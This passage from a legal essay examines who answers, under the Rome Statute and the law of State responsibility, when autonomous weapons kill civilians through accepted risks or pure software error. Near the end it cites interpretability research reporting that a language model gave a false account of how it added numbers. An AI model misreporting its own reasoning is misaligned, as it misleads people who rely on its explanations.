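The April article ends by proposing an amendment to the Rome Statute and asking whether the international community will ever be willing to adopt one. There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Member States would have to adopt the amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and seven-eighths of them would then have to ratify it before it took effect. Seixas Nunes names 11 countries that are developing autonomous technology or oppose early regulation, and five of them (India, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States) have not joined the ICC. The court could try their nationals only in certain circumstances, such as for crimes committed on a member's territory.

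Article 30 is also the default rule for the whole Statute, so adding *dolus eventualis* to it would make it easier to convict people of many crimes unrelated to AWS. Some governments would surely resist that. Tsilonis proposes a narrower change, a new Article 8 *tris* on liability for crimes committed with lethal autonomous weapons.

Any amendment would have to define *dolus eventualis*, which courts have used in different senses. The Bemba judges quote several formulations from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In one, the accused must have known that their group's actions were "most likely" to lead to the result. In another, even a minimal risk can be enough if the accused showed manifest indifference to human life. The programmer who accepted an 18% risk would not be guilty under the first formulation but might be under the second.

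The need for an amendment is also hard to reconcile with Seixas-Nunes's claim that there is no responsibility gap. For these accidents, the claim depends on a rule that three chambers of the ICC have rejected. Without that rule, the ICC would have to acquit the programmer who accepted the risk, and only the State would be responsible at the international level. This gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, because someone is to blame, but convicting them is difficult.

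### Whether the law on attacking civilians is already enough

A change in interpretation might make the amendment unnecessary. The words "unless otherwise provided" in Article 30 allow individual crimes to have a different *mens rea*, and some lawyers think the crime of attacking civilians has one. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking them "wilfully". Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) explains that war crimes generally require wilful action, which means intent for some violations and recklessness for others. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case, about the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" includes recklessness. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) examines how far later cases support that view.

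The Rome Statute, however, punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and "intentionally" is narrower than "wilfully". Marta Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, still favours reading it to include *dolus eventualis* and recklessness. She thinks this would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an attack that uses AI. Judges could adopt this reading without a new treaty, but they would have to explain why it is consistent with the rule of strict interpretation.

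The other obvious charge, launching a disproportionate attack, has the same problem. The Statute requires that the attacker knew the attack "will cause" clearly excessive civilian harm, so knowing that it might again seems insufficient.

Bo also finds, less encouragingly for Seixas-Nunes, that even *dolus eventualis* would not be enough to convict in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because working with the machine changes what the people are aware of. An operator whose screen shows "military vehicle, 97%" may sincerely not suspect that the target is an ambulance, and someone who has not foreseen a risk cannot have accepted it. A lower threshold would therefore be much more useful against people who had the test report than against those who trusted the result.

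### Suppliers, bystanders and commanders

Lowering the threshold in Article 30 might not be enough to convict even the programmer who accepted the risk, because somebody else launched the drone. Under Article 25, a person who assists a crime, including by providing the means, must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Amending Article 30 would not remove this requirement. To avoid having to prove that purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that the programmer committed the crime jointly with the commander, or through a commander who did not know about the defect. Joint commission is easier to prove if both read the report and agreed to go ahead.

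Failing to act raises a different problem. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical AWS that is programmed to attack a tank but moves to attack a bus full of civilians, while its operator does nothing to stop it. The operator may by then be almost certain of what will happen, which would satisfy Article 30, but the Rome Statute has no general rule of criminal responsibility for omissions. *Dolus eventualis* would not solve this problem, because what is missing is an act. Bo later wrote an article on the question, which the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces.

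The Statute does punish some failures to act by commanders. Under Article 28, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, and it made a difference to Bemba. The judges in 2009 found too little evidence of intent to try him as a co-perpetrator, so they sent him to trial as a commander instead. (The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018.)

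Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, gives two reasons why a court could not use Article 28 to convict a commander who ignored the tests if the supposed subordinate is the AWS. First, the rule concerns relationships between people. Commanders train soldiers, promote them and threaten them with punishment, and a drone cannot respond to any of this as a soldier does. Second, the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its *mens rea*, and a machine has no guilty mind.

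Spadaro was replying in part to *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), which argues that a commander's control over an AWS is similar enough to control over soldiers for command responsibility to apply, because the commander can withdraw it, replace it, or limit where and for how long it operates. Spadaro answers that commanders can do these things with any weapon, and nobody treats other weapons as subordinates. This seems right, and Seixas-Nunes can hardly disagree, since he insists that an AWS is a weapon, not an agent.

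But the programmer is a person, and may be under the commander's effective control. If the programmer deliberately made the drone attack ambulances, a commander who should have known could be guilty under Article 28. If the programmer only accepted the risk that it would, they have probably committed no crime under the present Statute, so the commander can't be held responsible for one. Seixas-Nunes's amendment could make accepting that risk a crime, and could therefore also make a commander liable for merely careless supervision of the programmer. That would extend liability considerably, which governments would presumably consider before ratifying the amendment.

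### Other writers' remedies

Few if any later writers appear to adopt or reject Seixas-Nunes's proposal by name, but several see the same problem and propose different solutions. In *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability*, Lee (2024) finds both direct criminal responsibility and command responsibility inadequate and calls for a new treaty modeled on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Such a treaty would be at least as hard to negotiate as an amendment to Article 30, but it could also limit the weapons themselves.

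Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that wartime mistakes need not leave an accountability gap, whether or not AI is involved. She is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who favours the use of AWS. The question remains open while armed forces buy more of these weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, which detects aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. It argues that the law has not caught up on who is responsible when such weapons kill the wrong person.

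## When the software errs and no person is at fault

Suppose an army tests a drone thoroughly and sends it into a neighbouring country to destroy rocket launchers. The drone mistakes irrigation pipes on three lorries for launch tubes and kills nine farmers. No tester had reason to think of such a load, and the programmers, reviewers and commander all did their jobs with care. Seixas-Nunes calls this an "error", a violation caused by the system's own processing without human fault, and holds that only the State that deployed the drone must answer for it.

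### Why he excludes individuals

In the introduction, Seixas-Nunes describes an error as a case in which the system "subverts the pre-given mission". The commander ordered an attack on launchers, and the drone did something else. Seixas-Nunes quotes the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who warns that the unpredictability of AWS may make it hard to establish an accused person's *mens rea*. Adding *dolus eventualis* to the Rome Statute would not help, because nobody foresaw the danger to the farmers.

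Crootof agrees, and thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable if no human being acted intentionally or recklessly. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, adds that a prosecution might fail even where the law punishes recklessness, since it is not clear that using the weapon departed from what a reasonable person would have done. Convicting the commander in the invented case would punish bad luck. Such misplaced blame is a real danger. Bo cites studies of air accidents which found that investigators kept blaming the pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying.

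### How the State becomes responsible

The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat most of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 31 requires the State to make full reparation.

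Attribution is the easiest step. A State acts through its organs, including its armed forces. Soldiers launched the drone, so the launch was an act of the State, and nobody has to show that the drone acted on the commander's behalf. Seixas-Nunes therefore does not need the theory of delegation he rejects. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, similarly bases the State's responsibility on the commander who authorises the weapon's use. For future systems that can change their own rules beyond a set framework, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the State. Seixas-Nunes could hardly accept that, because he insists that an AWS is never an agent.

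The next step is to find a breach. The farmers were civilians, and the rule of distinction prohibits attacks on civilians. State responsibility has no general *mens rea* requirement, so the State cannot escape responsibility merely because nobody meant to kill them. For this reason, McDougall finds no convincing argument that AWS raise a unique difficulty for State responsibility. But an individual rule may still contain its own mental element, and the deploying State's lawyers would look for one.

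The State would have to pay compensation for the deaths and the lorries. It would also owe "satisfaction", which usually means acknowledging the breach or apologising. If the circumstances required it, the State would have to guarantee that the breach would not happen again, perhaps by grounding its drones until engineers had fixed the fault. Normally the farmers' State, not their families, has the right to claim reparation.

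The State would owe the same reparation if the strike were an accident in the book's sense, since a careless commander also belongs to its armed forces. The distinction between accident and error affects only whether a person may also be held accountable.

### The duty to ensure respect

Seixas-Nunes also relies on Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions and requires States "to respect and to ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. In the April 2022 article, he reads "ensure" as imposing positive duties, above all to train armed forces in the law and in what AWS can do. He cites the legal scholar Marco Longobardo, who wants military programmers to be experts in these weapons so that fewer errors harm civilians. The duty also covers groups that act on a State's instructions, so a State could not avoid it by lending its drones to such a militia.

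A State can breach such duties before it uses a weapon. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin includes among these breaches a State's failure, when developing or acquiring a system, to ensure that it complies with international law.

However, this duty is of little use when a strike results from a true error. In his 2021 article in the *Brooklyn Journal of International Law*, Seixas-Nunes describes the obligations in Common Article 1 as ones of due diligence. A State meets such a duty by taking proper care, whatever the result, and the attacking State in the invented case did so. If it had skipped the training or the tests, the farmers' State could rely on Common Article 1, but then somebody would probably have been at fault and the strike would be an accident. For an error, the claim has to rest on the duty to "respect" the law,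 and therefore on the rule against attacking civilians.

### Errors that somebody accepted

In the April article, Seixas Nunes writes of the "inherent unpredictability" of autonomous technology. A commander who believes him knows that the drone may eventually attack something it should not. If that knowledge is enough for *dolus eventualis*, most errors become risks that somebody accepted, so stressing unpredictability makes it harder for Seixas Nunes to say that nobody was at fault.

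Testing does not remove the problem. Even if a drone makes 3,000 test attacks without a failure, its true rate of unlawful strikes could still be almost 0.1%. At that rate, an army that goes on to make 5,000 real attacks would make about five unlawful ones on average. Its commanders do not know that the drone will mistake pipes for launch tubes, but they can foresee that it might misidentify something.

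The best solution is probably to require that the commander knew of a fairly specific danger. According to *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, rigorous testing usually shows in detail how a system functions and when it is likely to fail. If the testers reported that long tubes on lorries confused the drone, and the commander sent it over farmland anyway, the commander accepted the risk. If the commander had no reason to suspect this problem, the strike was an error.

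On this approach, an army that sent the same drone over the same farms the next day could no longer call the failure an error for which nobody was at fault. McDougall considers an AWS that attacks indiscriminately because of an unintended programming mistake. She argues that once the problem is apparent, whoever decides to keep using the weapon is likely to have the *mens rea* for attacking civilians and for wilful killing, even under the present Statute.

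Some errors would still be nobody's fault, because taking a known risk is not always wrong. Artillery officers know that some shells go astray, and nobody prosecutes them for every one. But under this approach, the less specific the test reports are, the less the commander can have foreseen, so the law would have to punish people who avoid finding out about the risks.

### The plea of honest mistake

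The deploying State may deny any breach by arguing that its forces honestly and reasonably believed they were attacking a rocket launcher. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a defence. On the strict view, forces breach the rule of distinction whenever they attack civilians, whatever they believed. On the other view, the rule prohibits making civilians the object of an attack, and someone who aims at a supposed launcher has not done that. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives the second view some support, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not require them to be right.

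The disagreement matters especially for errors because, by definition, everybody took care, so the State will usually have good evidence that its mistake was reasonable. Seixas-Nunes defines an error as a violation, which assumes the strict view. If courts took the other view, there might be no breach and no reparation, and the responsibility gap would reopen.

Seixas-Nunes could reply that a mistaken belief must be somebody's belief, and on his account a weapon cannot have beliefs. No soldier saw the lorries, so no soldier was mistaken about them. But the State could answer that the commander held a more general belief, made reasonable by the tests, that the drone would attack only launchers. I think a court could accept that answer.

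A treaty could rule out the plea. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which Seixas-Nunes refers to in his pages on State responsibility for errors, makes the launching State liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. Crootof's related idea of "war torts" would make States responsible for serious violations by AWS even if no individual was guilty.

### What the United States paid for Flight 655

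On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and can fire automatically, correctly showed the plane climbing, but the US Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported it descending towards them. The crew misread good data under stress, so this was not an error in the book's sense. The case is still useful evidence of how a State behaves when its forces kill civilians by mistake.

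The United States expressed regret but maintained that the ship had acted in self-defence, and it prosecuted nobody. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. As part of a larger settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It paid *ex gratia*, without accepting a legal duty to pay, and did not admit breaking international law.

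The families could therefore receive money without a criminal conviction, as Seixas-Nunes's argument requires. But the settlement took more than seven years, and it did not include an acknowledgement of breach, which satisfaction can require. A State whose AWS had killed civilians would probably prefer to settle on similar terms.

### The accountability trap

Iran brought its case under civil-aviation treaties that refer disputes to the court, although the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. The Geneva Conventions have no such clause. In the invented case, the farmers' State could sue there only if the deploying State had consented in some other way. The families would also struggle to sue in their own courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing victims of Nazi war crimes to sue Germany in Italian courts.

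In the Brooklyn article, Seixas-Nunes discusses the weakness of enforcement. He first argues, as he does in the book, for attributing errors to the deploying State. He then examines what States do in practice, and warns of an "accountability trap" because they are silent about their obligations on weaponry.

Others have found similar problems. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed cites Natalia Jevglevskaja's finding that States have implemented the duty of legal review poorly. Most have no review mechanism, and Reed thinks many have self-interested reasons to avoid international rules.

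The Brooklyn article's title refers to a "procedural accountability gap", while the book, published a year later, denies that there is a responsibility gap. The two positions are compatible because the article is about enforcement, not about whether a rule exists. States are also reluctant to answer for ordinary bombing, so this problem is not unique to AWS.

The trap weakens his argument about errors more than his argument about accidents. If a person was at fault, a court martial or the ICC may still act when the State refuses to pay. After an error, State responsibility is the only legal remedy he offers. If nobody can enforce it, the families are no better off than if there were no rule.

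### Whether payment is enough

According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that the accountability problem had no plausible solution and called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. State responsibility is unlikely to satisfy people who want individuals punished. McDougall observes that most people worried about the accountability gap think other remedies do not capture the seriousness of an unlawful killing.

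McDougall uses "accountability" to mean only individual criminal responsibility, and argues that it is the wrong basis for deciding whether to ban AWS. She argues that States can amend the law if they want somebody to be criminally liable, and should base their decision about a ban on any other objections they have to the weapons. She and Seixas-Nunes both reject the gap as a reason for a ban, but her argument does not depend on existing law having already filled it.

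Reed proposes "imputed accountability" to satisfy the demand for a human reckoning that she finds in many cultures and religions. It would hold people or institutions liable for acts they may not have committed themselves. She admits that its prospects are very small. It would also be unfair if it meant punishing an individual for a true error, for the reason Crootof gives.

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, offers a more practical supplement, "administrative accountability", by which she means inquiries, disciplinary measures and reforms within the armed forces or the government. These do not depend on criminal law's strict requirement of intent, and they can change an organisation as well as penalise a person. For example, after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members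 but brought no criminal charges. In the invented case nobody would deserve discipline, but an inquiry could discover the problem with the pipes and stop further flights. Dickinson acknowledges that this works only if officials are willing to pursue it.

McDougall and Dickinson both wrote before the book appeared. Seixas-Nunes discusses administrative accountability, and his index has several entries for Dickinson but none for McDougall.

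### Mistakes by soldiers and by machines

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) compares AWS with real soldiers, whose biases, fear and fatigue distort their decisions. Soldiers already kill civilians without committing a crime, for instance when they mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap for AWS matters only if it is larger than the one for soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks AWS will eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

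Bo's 2025 reply accepts that the gap now exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that the word "mistake" can conceal failures of a whole targeting process, in which everyone involved can believe somebody else was responsible. She also doubts that investigators can cleanly separate human errors from machine errors, because people select and label the training data and the software then influences what other people believe. She quotes a report that Israeli personnel sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender before authorising a bombing.

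If she is right, pure errors in Seixas-Nunes's sense will be rare. In the invented case, somebody chose which vehicles to include in the tests. The choice was reasonable, but an investigator would have to examine it before accepting that nobody was at fault.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies to Bo and other critics that the comparison is empirical. He argues that a State may use an AWS only in situations where the AWS complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would, and that the State must show that it does. He thinks AWS may meet this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. This is close to Seixas-Nunes's view that what matters is whether humans or machines comply better.

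Heller does not respond in this article to Bo's argument about accountability, and Bo has the better case on that point. A lower death toll is a good reason to use a weapon, but it does not determine who will answer to the families of those who are still killed. Neither of the 2025 articles cites Seixas-Nunes's book, and it is unclear whether Heller's 2023 article does.

### Factual algorithms

A court can apply these rules only if it can find out what happened. Seixas-Nunes proposes factual algorithms to help with this. They would report the facts behind the software's selection.

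A court needs more evidence to decide whether a person was at fault than to find the State responsible on the strict view. For the State, it needs to know that the State's forces launched the drone and that the drone attacked civilians. Launch records, radar tracks and wreckage may be enough to show this. For a person, it also needs the camera images, the software version, the label and confidence the network gave the lorries, the limits the commander set, and the warnings in the test reports.

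Ordinary logging can supply much of this. A log could record that the drone labelled a lorry "launcher" with 94% confidence from particular images. It would not show why the network classified the pipes as launch tubes, which is much harder to establish. In the April article, Seixas Nunes quotes the philosopher Daniel Innerarity's warning that machine learning can make "deductive explanations impossible".

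Research offers partial help through some tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. But Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that several of these tools produced similar pictures even after the researchers had randomised the network's connections, so those pictures could not have been a reliable guide to what the network had learned.

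More recent methods trace a network's internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, although it had used a different one. They studied a language model, not a targeting system, but this finding is a good reason not to rely on a factual algorithm that only generates an explanation after the event.

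Experts could learn more by replaying the attack. If the State has kept the sensor data and an exact copy of the network, the experts can digitally remove the pipes and see whether the label changes. This could show that the label depended on the pipes, even if nobody understands how the network processed them. If the drone learns during its missions, the State would need to save a copy of the network from the moment of the attack.

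The deploying State would control nearly all this evidence and might refuse, on security grounds, to release it. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a State to rely more freely on inference because the evidence was in territory under the other side's exclusive control. A court could apply similar reasoning to missing logs. A State that had chosen not to record what its drones did would then find it harder to prove that its mistake was reasonable.
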